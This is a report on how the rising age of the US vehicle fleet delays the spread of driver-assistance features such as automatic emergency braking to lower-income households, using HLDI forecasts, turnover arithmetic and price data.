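# Vehicle fleet age and the spread of driver-assistance technology to lower-income car owners

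## Driver assistance and how cars pass from owner to owner

Driver assistance is equipment that can warn the driver, brake or steer while the driver remains responsible for driving. It is first sold in new cars, and in the United States better-off households buy most of those. Other households get the same equipment years later, when the cars are resold. How long they wait depends on how long cars last, what new cars and repairs cost, and whether the equipment still works when a car reaches its third or fourth owner.

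### What the equipment does

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a frontal collision is imminent. A camera behind the windshield, a radar behind the grille, or both measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before impact. A car doing 30 mph covers 44 feet a second, so it would reach a stopped car 88 feet ahead in two seconds. Hard braking on dry asphalt stops a car from that speed in roughly 40 feet, which leaves the driver about a second to respond to a warning before the system has to brake. Even when it is too late to avoid the crash, full braking over the last 20 feet lowers the speed at impact from 30 mph to about 20.

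Lane keeping uses a camera to follow the painted lines and gently steers the car back if it drifts toward one without a turn signal on. The simpler lane departure warning only beeps or shakes the wheel. Blind spot monitoring uses radars in the corners of the rear bumper and lights a lamp in the side mirror when another vehicle is in the area the mirrors miss. The basic form only warns, so it prevents a crash only if the driver notices the lamp and waits.

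Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane, whereas lane keeping steers only when the car nears the edge. Systems that continuously control both speed and steering are called driving automation. The simplest form, found in many cars, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering and can operate for minutes or hours at a time.

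SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. AEB, blind spot monitoring and lane keeping are level 0 because they warn or intervene only for a moment. A level 1 system continuously controls either speed or steering. A level 2 system continuously controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over without notice. Adaptive cruise control with lane centering is level 2, as are more elaborate products such as General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. A level 3 system monitors the road itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when the system requests it. A level 4 system needs no human driver within set conditions, such as inside one city. A level 5 system would drive itself anywhere.

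Two of these differences matter for used cars. AEB runs in the background on every trip, while a level 2 system works only when the driver turns it on. Level 4 has so far reached the public mainly through taxi services run by companies such as Waymo, which own the vehicles. Passengers don't need to own a car to use these services, so the used market has little effect on who gets access to level 4.

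### One car, several owners

Suppose a compact SUV leaves a dealer's lot in 2026 with AEB, blind spot monitoring and, because the buyer paid for an upper trim, adaptive cruise control with lane centering. The buyer probably earns well above the median income. The average new vehicle now costs more than $51,000, a record (Rubin, 2026, *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S.*). Two years earlier, when the average was about $45,000, Todd Campau, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, called the price "prohibitively high for a lot of households" (Fortune, 2024). Some first owners are leasing and rental companies, which buy new cars in bulk and sell them after a few years.

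A car's first buyer chooses the equipment that later owners get. A household shopping for a used car in 2034 can choose among the cars that people bought new in 2026, but it cannot order an option that the first owner declined. Its choices also depend on how many cars manufacturers built. Used cars from 2020 and the years after are scarce today because pandemic shortages cut production.

The SUV usually changes hands for the first time after three to seven years, often through a dealer and sometimes with a new manufacturer's warranty. Middle-income households buy many of their cars at this stage, as do richer households that want to avoid the steep early loss of value. Once the car is ten or more years old, it tends to sell privately or through a small lot, for a fraction of its original price. Lower-income households (in this report, the bottom two fifths of the income distribution unless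 a study uses another measure) mostly buy at this stage. Eventually a repair costs more than the car is worth, or a crash makes it a total loss, meaning the insurer pays the owner instead of repairing the car. Most such cars go to a scrapyard, while others go to countries that import used vehicles, where they may run for years more.

Real owners fit this sequence loosely. The *Wall Street Journal* profiled several in June 2026, in an article that the Chinese blogger 铅笔如有神助 (2026) reposted in translation as *华尔街日报：美国人换汽车越来越慢*. Scott Loring, who manages service at a repair shop in Holbrook, Massachusetts, describes the expected pattern. He sees new cars in the wealthy neighborhoods, while his own customers are mostly blue-collar and trying to keep old cars going. But a retired pastor and his wife, a retired teacher, could afford a new car and still drive a 2010 Honda and a 2014 Toyota because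 they have no interest in replacing them. An employee of an accounting firm keeps a 2001 Honda with more than 280,000 miles on it for the winters. A car's age is therefore a poor proxy for its owner's income, and a study of what poorer households drive has to measure both.

Chris Gleason, from Illinois, wanted a new vehicle six years ago but could not find one during the shortage, so he bought a used Toyota pickup with 22,000 miles on it. He plans to drive it for 15 more years. By then it will be more than 20 years old and have little useful life left for another owner. When people keep well-equipped vehicles this long, fewer reach poorer buyers at ten or twelve years old. Anecdotes cannot show how common this is, but national figures clearly show that people are keeping cars longer.

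### The American fleet

The fleet, meaning all cars and light trucks (including SUVs, pickups and vans) registered for use in the country, now numbers more than 293 million vehicles with an average age of 13 years. Lange (2026), in *America's Cars Keep Getting Older. These 4 Auto Parts Stocks Get Paid*, takes these figures from the management of O'Reilly Automotive, a chain of parts stores. O'Reilly has a commercial interest in an older fleet, but other sources give nearly the same age. In December, a Toyota executive called 13 years an all-time record (Kirchner 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*). The Auto Care Association, a trade group, puts the average at 12.9 years in its *New Report* (2026) and expects the fleet to pass 301 million vehicles by 2029.

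S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), which draws on registrations, is the best source for the scrappage rate, the share of the fleet that leaves use in a year. In May 2025 the company counted 289 million vehicles, 3 million more than a year before, and put the scrappage rate at 4.5%. These figures are consistent, since owners registered just over 16 million new vehicles in 2024 and scrapping 4.5% of the fleet removes about 13 million, for a net gain of about 3 million.

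The average age of 13 years is for cars now in use, most of which have years ahead of them. The average lifespan is therefore longer, just as a country's life expectancy is far above the average age of its residents. Dividing the fleet of 289 million vehicles by the 16 million that enter each year gives a rough lifespan of about 18 years, while dividing it by the 13 million that leave gives about 22. The two results would agree if the fleet were constant in size, but for a slowly growing fleet the lifespan is somewhere between them. The compact SUV from 2026 will therefore probably still be on the road into the mid-2040s.

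Between 2015 and 2025, the vehicle scrappage rate averaged about one-fifth below that of the previous 15 years, according to estimates by the research firm Lang Marketing in aftermarket MATTERS's *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026). As a result, about 22 million vehicles that would have been scrapped were not. The rate fell to 4.2% during the chip shortage, its lowest in 20 years, according to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers. It has since recovered only slightly, and Automotive Fleet put it at 4.6% in January 2024.

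The average age has risen accordingly, from 10.4 years in 2008 to 11.4 in 2014, 12.1 in 2021 and 13 at the start of 2026. These figures come from Herald Economy's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean newspaper report that draws on the Japanese daily *Nikkei* and attributes the rise to better durability as well as high prices and loan rates. Durability slows the arrival of new equipment in the fleet as a whole, but it also means that a 15-year-old car with AEB can still be worth buying for a poorer household.

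The trend is the same in Britain, though the average age is lower. The average car there was nine years and ten months old in 2025, up from seven years and five months in 2015 (Littlechild, 2026, *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing*).

The average age of American vehicles also varies widely by type and state. Passenger cars averaged 14.5 years and light trucks 11.9 in S&P Global Mobility's data, because buyers of new vehicles have turned to SUVs and pickups. Automotive Fleet reports that more than 27 million passenger cars have left the fleet since 2020, while just over 13 million new ones have entered it. Someone shopping for an inexpensive used sedan is therefore choosing from an older and shrinking stock. Montana's average is over five years above the national figure. Mississippi and Alabama are also above it, while Texas is well below, at 11 years in the S&P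 data that 铅笔如有神助 reproduced.

### Why showrooms and roads differ

The average vehicle on American roads in 2026 dates from about 2013, when only a minority of models, many of them luxury cars, offered automatic emergency braking (AEB). Nearly every new car now has AEB, so the share of new cars with it greatly overstates the share of all cars on the road that have it.

Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts that Americans will buy about 16.1 million new light vehicles this year, or 5.5% of the fleet. If every carmaker began installing a feature on every new car on January 1, about one car in 18 would have it after one year, a little over a quarter of cars after five years, and at most 55% after ten, less any destroyed in crashes. Real features spread more slowly because carmakers usually start with expensive models and optional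 packages. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit that compiles injury statistics, expects driver assistance to take decades to spread through the whole fleet, and it cites a forecast that AEB will be on only about 55% of registered vehicles in 2029.

Even a correct count of equipped cars can mislead, because "has AEB" can mean four things: that the carmaker *offered* the feature on that model, that the factory *installed* it on that particular car, that the installed system is *working*, or that the driver has it *switched on*. A fault can disable an installed system, and a new windshield can leave the camera aimed slightly wrong, so that the system misjudges distance until a shop recalibrates it.

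A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose automatic emergency braking (AEB) was optional on a model, and 60 of 100 first buyers paid for it. Ten years later, perhaps 54 of those 60 systems still work, and 50 of the 54 drivers leave them on. A researcher using sales brochures would report that AEB was available on 100% of the cars, and one checking each car's build record by its identification number would find it installed on 60%, but only 50% would have a working system switched on.

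Some driver-assistance features are more likely than others to be switched on in cars where they work. In many cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) turns back on at every start, so a driver who dislikes it has to disable it each time. Lane keeping often stays off once a driver has turned it off. Adaptive cruise control with lane centering is off by default, so the share of cars that have it is a poor guide to the share of miles driven with it on.

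The usual measure of a feature's spread is the equipped share, the percentage of the fleet that has it installed. This is a compromise between counting the cars for which carmakers offered the feature, which is less strict, and counting the cars on which it works, which is much harder.

### The delay and its cost

One of the two main questions is how long the adoption delay lasts, meaning the number of years by which one group's equipped share trails another's. As a hypothetical example, if half the cars of high-income households had AEB in 2024 and lower-income households reached the same share in 2030, the delay would be six years. The delay can differ between features, and it can lengthen if new cars become more expensive or if better-off owners keep their cars longer.

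How much a six-year delay affects safety depends on the feature. The delay matters a great deal if the feature prevents many serious crashes, and hardly at all if it mainly spares the driver some effort on the highway. It also affects people outside the households that wait. When AEB stops a new SUV short of a 2009 sedan at a traffic light, it protects the people in both cars, but neither driver has that protection when the sedan, which lacks AEB, is the car behind.

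## How quickly a new feature spreads through the cars on the road

Lower-income households wait longer than others for new equipment, but everyone shares part of the wait, because a feature can spread through the fleet only as fast as new cars replace old ones. If every new car has a feature from some date on and no earlier car does, then ten years later the cars with the feature are those less than ten years old. If the fleet's mix of ages stays the same, half of all cars have the feature once the time since that date equals the fleet's median age.

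### The turnover arithmetic

S&P Global Mobility counted 289 million vehicles in 2025. If 16 million new ones enter each year, which is close to Mobility Global's forecast for 2026, new vehicles make up 5.5% of the fleet. To keep the fleet's size constant, this example assumes that 16 million vehicles also leave each year, although the real number is nearer 13 million. How fast the feature spreads then depends on which 16 million leave.

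If every car lasts equally long, each one leaves the fleet at about age 18 (289 divided by 16). Ages are spread evenly between 0 and 18, so the average is 9. Every car that leaves is an old one without the feature, so the equipped share rises by a steady 5.5 percentage points a year. Half the fleet has the feature after nine years and all of it after 18.

At the other extreme, owners scrap cars of every age at the same rate. Some of the scrapped cars already have the feature, so replacing them doesn't raise the equipped share. Each year, owners scrap 5.5% of the remaining unequipped cars. The share without the feature is 94.5% after one year, 0.945 × 0.945 = 89% after two, and 0.945 to the power t after t years. It falls to about half after 12 years but takes 53 years to reach 5%. The average age in this fleet is 18 years, twice as high as in the previous case, even though the same number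 of cars enter and leave each year in both.

The real average age of about 13 years lies between 9 and 18 because owners scrap few young cars and many old ones. A rough compromise is to assume that 1.5% of cars leave the fleet each year up to age ten and 10% a year after that. This keeps the average lifespan at 18 years and gives an average age of about 12. It also puts roughly 40% of the fleet between 6 and 14 years old, close to the nearly 38% that S&P Global Mobility found in 2024.

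| How owners scrap cars | Average age | Half the fleet has the feature | 95% has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car at age 18 | 9 years | after 9 years | after 17 years |
| 1.5% a year to age ten, then 10% a year | 12 years | after just under 10 years | after a little over 30 years |
| 5.5% a year at every age | 18 years | after 12 years | after 53 years |

These fleets reach the halfway point at nearly the same time, but their dates for reaching 95% differ by decades. The halfway date depends mostly on how many new cars enter the fleet, and the 95% date on how long the oldest cars stay on the road. Forecasts of when a feature will reach half the fleet are therefore much more reliable than forecasts for 95%. The old cars that delay the 95% date are also the cheap ones, which lower-income households mostly buy.

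Selling an extra million new cars a year would add only about a third of a percentage point a year to the share of cars with the feature, and Mobility Global does not expect sales to return even to their pre-pandemic level this decade. Growth in the fleet slows the spread. If the fleet keeps adding 3 million vehicles a year while sales stay at 16 million, ten years of new cars will make up at most 50% of it, compared with 55% if the fleet stayed the same size. The extra vehicles are old ones that owners have kept, mainly because replacing them is expensive.

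### Why real features take longer

Carmakers almost never put a feature on every new car at once. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) first appeared in the United States in model year 2006. By model year 2015 it was standard on 6% of the models on sale and optional on another 33%, but only about 4% of registered vehicles were of a model and year that offered it. These figures come from *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that collects data from insurers. The report is the main source on how common driver assistance is in the American fleet.

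The turnover delay explains part of the gap between 39% of models and 4% of vehicles. The rest arises because new features usually start on luxury cars, which sell in small numbers, so a count of models overstates how common a feature is, even among new cars.

The slow spread of a feature through new cars adds to the delay from slow fleet turnover. If the share of new cars with a feature rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, the fleet runs about five years behind where it would have been if all new cars had gained the feature at the start. The rise took longer than ten years for the features that became nearly universal on new cars, and about 16 years in each of three cases. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, arrived in model year 1995, and federal rules required it on all new light vehicles from September 2011. Rear cameras took from model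 year 2002 to May 2018. AEB took from 2006 to September 2022, the deadline by which 20 carmakers had voluntarily agreed to fit it to nearly all their vehicles.

HLDI expects stability control to be available on 95% of registered vehicles in 2034, rear cameras to be installed on 95% in 2040, and AEB in 2045. So each feature takes another 22 or 23 years to reach 95% after carmakers have put it on practically every new car. That is less than the 30-odd years in the compromise case above, partly because many cars on the road already had the feature by then. Going from the first model to 95% of the fleet takes 38 or 39 years.

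### How HLDI makes its forecasts

No government register records which American cars have AEB. HLDI has to build its estimates from several kinds of data.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) starts with registration counts bought from S&P Global, which give the number of vehicles on the road in each calendar year by model year, make and model. The 2024 edition of its analysis uses data from 1976 to 2023 and looks back as far as 40 model years. HLDI matches each entry to its own equipment database, which lists each feature as "standard", "optional" or "not available". It then adds the standard and optional vehicles to get the share of the fleet on which the feature was available. In 2023, automatic emergency braking (AEB) was available on 36.3% of the fleet, as standard on 20.6% and as an option on 15.7%.

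HLDI then estimates how many buyers took the option. Thirteen manufacturers have given it lists of vehicle identification numbers that show what the factory installed on each car. HLDI uses regressions on these lists to relate the installation rate to a car's model year, size, class and base price, and applies the results to the manufacturers that supplied nothing. In the worst case it has only model year and price to work with. It estimated that 27.5% of the fleet had AEB. AEB was standard on 20.6% of the fleet, so the other 6.9% had it because buyers chose it. It was optional on 15.7% of the fleet, which means buyers chose it on about 44% of those cars. The same calculation gives 63% for rear cameras.

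First buyers' choices about optional equipment have a lasting effect on how many cars have a feature. HLDI finds that a feature reaches half the fleet one to five years later if only cars with it installed are counted, rather than every car on which it was offered.

HLDI projects the future fleet by estimating how many cars will enter and leave it. For new cars, it averages registrations in 2018, 2019 and 2021 to 2023, leaving out the pandemic year 2020, when registrations fell by 22%. It then adds 0.7% a year, the average growth of the past 30 years. For departures, it calculates the rate at which each model year shrank from one age to the next, averages 30 years of these rates, and applies the average to future cars of the same age. Because cars have been lasting longer, it also lowers the attrition rate by 0.19% with each successive model year.

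What remains is the equipment on future cars. HLDI fits a probit regression to the past data, an equation that produces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%:

share with the feature = Φ(a + b × calendar year + c × model year)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share, and a, b and c are the values that best fit the data so far. The curve rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again as it nears 100%. HLDI multiplies the predicted share for each model year by the number of cars of that model year still on the road, adds the results and divides the total by the size of the fleet. It adjusts the AEB forecast for the carmakers' voluntary commitment, which past data alone would not predict.

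### What share of cars has each feature

The table gives HLDI's estimates for 2023 and its dates for reaching 95%, both from the 2024 edition. The forecasts for 2029 come from the May 2025 update, as the National Safety Council reports them.

| Feature | First model year | Equipped share in 2023 | Forecast for 2029 | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear camera | 2002 | 57% | 78% | 2040 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 47% | 68% | 2043 |
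| Front crash prevention (warning, braking or both) | 2000 | 32% | 59% | 2044 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 30% | 56% | 2045 |
| AEB | 2006 | 28% | 55% | 2045 |
| Lane departure warning (with or without lane keeping) | 2005 | 28% | 54% | 2045 |
| High-beam assist | 2008 | 24% | – | 2046 |
| AEB that detects pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | – | 2046 |
| Rear AEB (brakes while reversing) | 2013 | 7% | – | 2050 |
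| Headlights that turn into curves | 2004 | 7% | 16% | after 2050 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | 2014 | 5% | 24% | after 2050 |

Stability control is missing from the table because HLDI had no data on how often buyers chose it as an option. It was available on 80% of registered vehicles in 2023.

The 2024 edition forecast AEB on 51% of vehicles in 2028, which is consistent with 55% a year later. A straight line between the 2023 estimate and the 2029 forecast would put AEB on a little over 40% of American vehicles at the end of 2026. The increase of about 4.5 percentage points a year is close to the 5.5 points that turnover allows, since nearly all new cars now have AEB and owners are scrapping few cars that have it. Growth must slow to an average of 2.5 points a year between 2029, at 55%, and 2045, at 95%, because more of the cars leaving the fleet will have AEB themselves.

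Adaptive cruise control with lane centering, the usual form of level 2 driving automation, is at a much earlier stage. In model year 2023 it was standard on 23% of models and optional on 31%. It was available on 12% of vehicles on the road but installed on only 5%, so most buyers who were offered it either declined it or chose a trim without it. Households that shop for ten-year-old cars will have trouble finding it well into the 2030s.

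A new feature may also fail to spread. Headlights that turn into curves were standard on 15% of models in 2015, and then on fewer each year until 2020. HLDI suggests that good fixed LED headlights had made them less necessary, since some cars without them earned the top rating in headlight tests. HLDI allows that curve-turning headlights may never reach most of the fleet, which could happen to any feature that carmakers can replace with something cheaper.

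### How accurate the forecasts have been

HLDI has published these forecasts since 2012, so some can now be checked against later estimates. Its sister organization, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported the forecasts for 2023 in *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (December 2019). AEB was forecast to rise from about 5% of the fleet in 2018 to 24% in 2023. HLDI later estimated that it had reached 28%, so the forecast underestimated the increase by about a sixth. Turning headlights were forecast to reach 10% but reached only 7%. HLDI correctly forecast that rear cameras would be the only one of these features on more than half of vehicles, though parking sensors came close at 47%.

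In *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024), Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council similarly compared HLDI's 2018 forecasts for 2022 with its later estimates for that year. He found the forecasts highly accurate, even for features whose equipped share had grown by 400%.

Both checks compare HLDI's projections with its own later estimates. The later estimates use actual registrations and lists of standard equipment, so they are a fair test of the projected sales, scrappage and spread among new models. But they rely on the same kind of guesswork about optional equipment, so the comparison would not reveal an error there, and nobody has inspected a random sample of American cars to see which features they have.

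Forecasting four or five years ahead is also easier because, as the arithmetic above shows, most of the cars that will be on the road in five years are there already. Longer forecasts have changed more. In *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expected stability control to be available on 95% of vehicles in 2029, but the 2024 edition put the date at 2034. The forecast for forward collision warning moved earlier. In 2012, when only about 1% of vehicles offered it, HLDI expected it to be available on 95% in 2049. By 2024, the date for the broader category of front crash prevention was 2044, even though that forecast used the stricter test of counting only vehicles with the equipment installed.

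The two errors have different causes. Carmakers put collision warning and AEB on new cars faster than the early trend suggested. Stability control was already required on new cars in 2012, so the five-year delay in its forecast must come almost entirely from old cars staying on the road longer than HLDI assumed that year, when it projected attrition at past rates.

HLDI's allowance for falling attrition now looks small. Lowering attrition by 0.19% with each model year reduces it by only about 4% over 20 model years. Scrappage fell by about a fifth from 2015 to 2025, according to aftermarket MATTERS, even though the fleet was older and more scrapping would be expected. HLDI found that small changes in attrition had little effect on its forecasts, but a fifth is not a small change. If owners continue to keep old cars as they have in the past decade, the forecast dates around 2045 are probably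 several years too early. The forecasts for 2029 would hardly change.

HLDI's projected dates also shift slightly between editions. In another edition, which Automotive Fleet summarized, blind spot monitoring and lane departure warning would reach 95% in 2043 instead of 2045, and rear cameras in 2039 instead of 2040. The date for AEB was 2045 in both editions. Differences of a year or two between features therefore mean very little.

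HLDI lists several weaknesses in its method. The probit curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it, and no feature has reached 100% yet, so there is no past data for the last few percent. Some of the cars still without a feature are collectors' vehicles that may never leave the fleet. Most estimates hardly changed when HLDI dropped one manufacturer at a time from its data on options, but dropping a few of them made a larger difference. HLDI also forecasts by model year alone and doesn't predict each brand's sales, so the forecasts would be less accurate if buyers shifted toward brands with more or less equipment. The method also leaves out the possibility that equipped cars survive longer than others, although HLDI found some evidence of this in earlier studies of Honda and Subaru models.

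### Other ways to count

HLDI's underlying data are private, and its estimates leave out some features, including adaptive cruise control on its own. Goodall tried to fill such gaps by finding an older feature that had once been about as common on new cars. Adaptive cruise control was standard on 15% of model year 2020 vehicles and optional on 55%. Lane departure warning had similar figures in model year 2018, at 16% and 55%. If the two features spread at the same speed, adaptive cruise control is two years behind. Lane departure warning was on 16% of the whole fleet in 2020, so Goodall estimates that adaptive cruise control was on 16% in 2022.

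For lane centering and for AEB that detects pedestrians, he did not even have figures for new cars. He estimated them by taking vehicle identification numbers from federal records of fatal crashes and looking them up in a government database that lists standard and optional equipment from model year 2017 onward. Of the 2021 models in fatal crashes that year, 67% had pedestrian-detecting AEB as standard. Stability control had been at a similar stage in 2008, so he assumed that pedestrian-detecting AEB would spread at the same rate and estimated that 25% of the fleet had it in 2022.

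That estimate is too high if HLDI's figures are right, because pedestrian-detecting AEB is a kind of AEB, and HLDI estimated that only 22% of vehicles had any kind of AEB in 2022. HLDI later put the pedestrian version at 21% in 2023. Goodall's estimate for lane centering, 8% in 2022, is also about double HLDI's figure for lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control, although his category is slightly wider. One likely reason for the pedestrian AEB error, which Goodall gives himself, is that he relied on the 2009 figure for stability control. Carmakers may already have been adding stability control faster because regulators had announced that it would become compulsory. Cars in fatal crashes may also differ from the fleet as a whole. The approach is useful for a rough figure when nothing better exists, but these errors suggest that it can be off by a factor of two for a feature that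 is still rare.

Goodall's paper gives HLDI's 2022 estimate for AEB as 22% in the text but 16% in the summary table. New cars make up about 5.5% of the fleet, so the equipped share could not have risen from 16% to 28% in a single year. A rise from 22% is just about possible, so the figure in the text must be correct.

Goodall also tried to estimate how many of the installed systems drivers leave on. He used IIHS researchers' 2016 observations of cars brought in for service at 14 dealerships around Washington, D.C. AEB was on in 93% of the cars that had it, and adaptive cruise control was enabled in 57%. Similarly, in a General Motors study of about 2,000 cars, drivers had forward collision warning on for 91% of driving time, but lane departure warning for only about half. If 93% still holds, about 26% of vehicles had AEB switched on in 2023, compared with the 28% that had it installed. The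 reduction is far greater for adaptive cruise control, and 57% is an upper limit on its use, because a driver can leave the system enabled and rarely use it. The IIHS observations are ten years old and come from dealerships in one metropolitan area. Owners of older cars are less likely to go to dealerships for service, so the observations are weak evidence about third or fourth owners.

Manufacturers could produce better counts by looking up every registered car's identification number in their build records to see which options each car was built with, but nothing requires them to. Police reports are not yet a good substitute. In Texas, officers recorded some form of automation on 0.23% of vehicles in crashes between March 2023 and July 2024, while HLDI's estimates imply a share many times higher. Researchers in Massachusetts tried to use the state's registrations but gave up, even after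 talking to insurers and the carmakers' association.

Vehicles in Montana are on average more than five years older than those in the country as a whole, according to S&P Global Mobility. Since the national share of vehicles with AEB grows by about 4.5 percentage points a year, Montana could easily be 15 or 20 points behind. HLDI's national figure would then badly mislead anyone using it to plan there. This counts against Goodall's suggestion that states can use the national figures because their fleets are unlikely to differ much from the country's.

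### Younger and older fleets abroad

The average car in China is less than seven years old, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old*, which gives no source for the age. If the median is close to the average, a feature that carmakers put on every new car from today would be on half of China's cars in six or seven years, compared with about ten in the United States. Registrations also suggest that new features spread faster in China. Carscoops reports nearly 44 million electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel cell vehicles at the end of 2025, equal to 12% of the fleet, which implies a fleet of about 366 million. It also reports 34.2 million new registrations that year, or 9% of the fleet. That figure probably includes motorcycles, because buyers in China purchase only about 27 million vehicles a year, but even 27 million would be more than 7% of the fleet, compared with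 5.5% in the United States.

A fleet can be young because most of its cars were bought recently, even if owners don't scrap cars early. Battery-electric cars in the United States averaged only 3.7 years old in S&P Global Mobility's 2025 data because few existed ten years earlier. Much of China's advantage also comes from recent growth. Its fleet is young because tens of millions of households recently bought their first car, and new equipment gains share there partly because new cars add to the fleet instead of replacing old ones. As growth slows, the fleet's average age will rise toward the level of richer countries unless owners scrap those first cars early. Carscoops notes that new-car sales in China had already been falling for months by July 2026. Even in this fast-moving market, vehicles with a plug or a fuel cell made up about half of new registrations in 2025 but only 12% of the fleet.

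Auto Service World's *Average vehicle age grows again in the U.S* reports that the average vehicle in Canada was 10.5 years old in mid-2024. That is more than two years below the American average and closer to Britain's. Turkey's average is higher than the American one, at 14.2 years at the end of 2025, according to official statistics in Anadolu Ajansı's *Otomobil ortalama yaşının artması, gözleri ekonomik ömrünü tamamlamış araçlara çevirdi*. The head of Turkey's car dealers' federation, who cited the figure, blamed the cost of cars and credit. He has an interest in selling more cars, but Americans give the same reasons.

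According to the carmakers' association ACEA, the average car in the European Union is a little over 12 years old, close to the American average. National averages range from about 8 years in Luxembourg to about 17 in Greece. New cars in both countries must meet the same equipment rules, but a feature that becomes compulsory across the EU could reach half of Greek cars most of a decade after it reaches half of Luxembourg's.

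## New-car prices and the decision to keep an older car

How long old cars stay on the road depends largely on whether their owners choose each year to keep or replace them. Keeping a car means paying for repairs and risking a breakdown, which can also cost a day's wages. Replacing it means paying the difference between the price of another car and what the old one sells for, plus loan interest and usually a higher insurance premium, because lenders require cover for damage to the car itself. A household gets new driver-assistance equipment only when it changes cars, so it waits longer for that equipment when replacement becomes more expensive relative to repair.

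### Prices and loans in 2026

Americans paid an average of $51,109 for a new vehicle in October, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Average New-Vehicle Prices Top $51,000, Reach Record High in October* (2026). *Average New Car Price Hits New Record High* (Woodard, 2026) lists prices of $28,000 for compact cars, $50,570 for midsize SUVs and $67,912 for full-size pickups.

The average new-car price is high partly because new-car buyers choose expensive models. Kelley Blue Book found that in November 2025, cars with a sticker price below $30,000 made up 7.5% of new-car sales, while 10.8% of new vehicles sold for $75,000 or more. Carmakers have also withdrawn most of their cheapest models. The Honda Fit and Toyota Yaris left the American market after model year 2020, the Chevrolet Spark and Hyundai Accent after 2022, the Kia Rio after 2023 and the Mitsubishi Mirage after 2024. Compact sedans such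 as the Toyota Corolla and small SUVs such as the Chevrolet Trax remain on sale. Subcompact SUVs averaged $31,113 in June, according to Kelley Blue Book's *As Buyers Gravitate Toward More Affordable Segments, Industry-Wide Vehicle Prices Hold Steady* (2026).

The average new-car loan in the third quarter of 2026 was $44,664 at 7% interest, with a record monthly payment of $787, according to data from the car-shopping website Edmunds (Witman, 2026, *Car payments just hit a record $787 a month*). A household earning $40,000 before tax would spend nearly a quarter of its income on that payment. Joseph Yoon, an analyst at Edmunds, told Witman that new-car buyers tend to have six-figure incomes.

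Just over a quarter of borrowers now take loans of seven years or more. Extending the average loan from five years to seven cuts the monthly payment from about $884 to $674 but raises the total interest from about $8,400 to $12,000. A longer loan also makes the car harder to sell early. Someone who borrowed the full $51,109 for seven years would still owe about $32,000 after three. That is close to a dealer's asking price for the car by then, and probably more than a dealer would pay for it. Long loans therefore probably keep some well-equipped cars off the used market for longer.

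Three-year-old used cars sold for an average of $32,039 in the same quarter, according to Edmunds' *Used-car shoppers can likely save more heading into 2027* (2026). That was 65.9% of their original sticker price, down from a peak of 76.6% in 2022. The $16,562 difference is the largest Edmunds has recorded. More of these cars may be reaching the market because leasing recovered in 2023, when Americans leased 2.59 million new vehicles, up from 2.06 million the year before. Even so, the average three-year-old car costs $4,000 more than the average new compact.

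Carscoops' *Used Cars Under $15K Are Vanishing, Down 20 Percent In A Year* (2026) reports that asking prices in July were up 13.9% in a year for used cars at least 15 years old, but only 3% for those under five. Cars under $15,000 fell from 20.6% of dealers' used stock to 16.4%. The figures come from Cox Automotive, which runs car auctions and owns Kelley Blue Book. Part of that drop reflects higher prices rather than fewer cars, since a car priced at $14,500 last year and $15,300 now is no longer counted. The figures also exclude private sales, which account for many sales of the oldest cars. Still, dealers had only 32 days' supply of cars under $15,000, compared with 46 days for used cars overall, so the cheaper cars were selling faster relative to the number in stock. CBT News reports that the average asking price for all used cars reached $27,235 in September, the highest since late 2022.

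### Keeping or replacing: an example

Suppose a household owns a 13-year-old sedan that would sell for $6,400. That is about the difference between the average new-car price and the average loan, so selling the sedan would cover the down payment. The table compares the cost of keeping the sedan for three more years with the cost of each of three replacements.

The prices, the 7% interest rate and the loss of value on new cars come from the figures above. Every loan runs for 69 months, the term at which the average loan has a $787 monthly payment. The other numbers are assumptions. The old sedan needs $1,500 of ordinary repairs a year. It also has a 15% annual chance of an engine or transmission failure costing $5,000, which adds an average of $750 a year. Towing, rental cars and missed work add $250, bringing the total to $2,500 a year. A newer car costs $1,000 a year more to insure, and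 a three-year-old car needs $500 of repairs a year.

| Cost over three years | Keep the sedan | New compact ($28,000) | Three-year-old car ($32,039) | Average new car ($51,109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | $3,000 | $9,500 | $9,000 | $17,400 |
| Loan interest | – | $3,500 | $4,200 | $7,300 |
| Extra insurance | – | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Repairs and breakdowns | $7,500 | – | $1,500 | – |
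| Total | $10,500 | $16,000 | $17,700 | $27,700 |

Keeping the sedan is by far the cheapest option. Its repairs would have to cost more than $4,300 a year before the new compact became cheaper, and more than $8,200 a year before the average new car did. Sales tax and the dealer's margin on resale would widen the gap, while better fuel economy would narrow it a little. People who replace a working car are mostly paying for reliability, comfort, space and safety. In this example, the new compact costs about $1,800 a year more than the sedan, and the extra money pays for AEB along with a new car's other advantages.

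Resale values matter almost as much as prices. If new cars still held 76.6% of their price after three years, as they did in 2022, the average new car would cost its owner $1,800 a year less than in the table.

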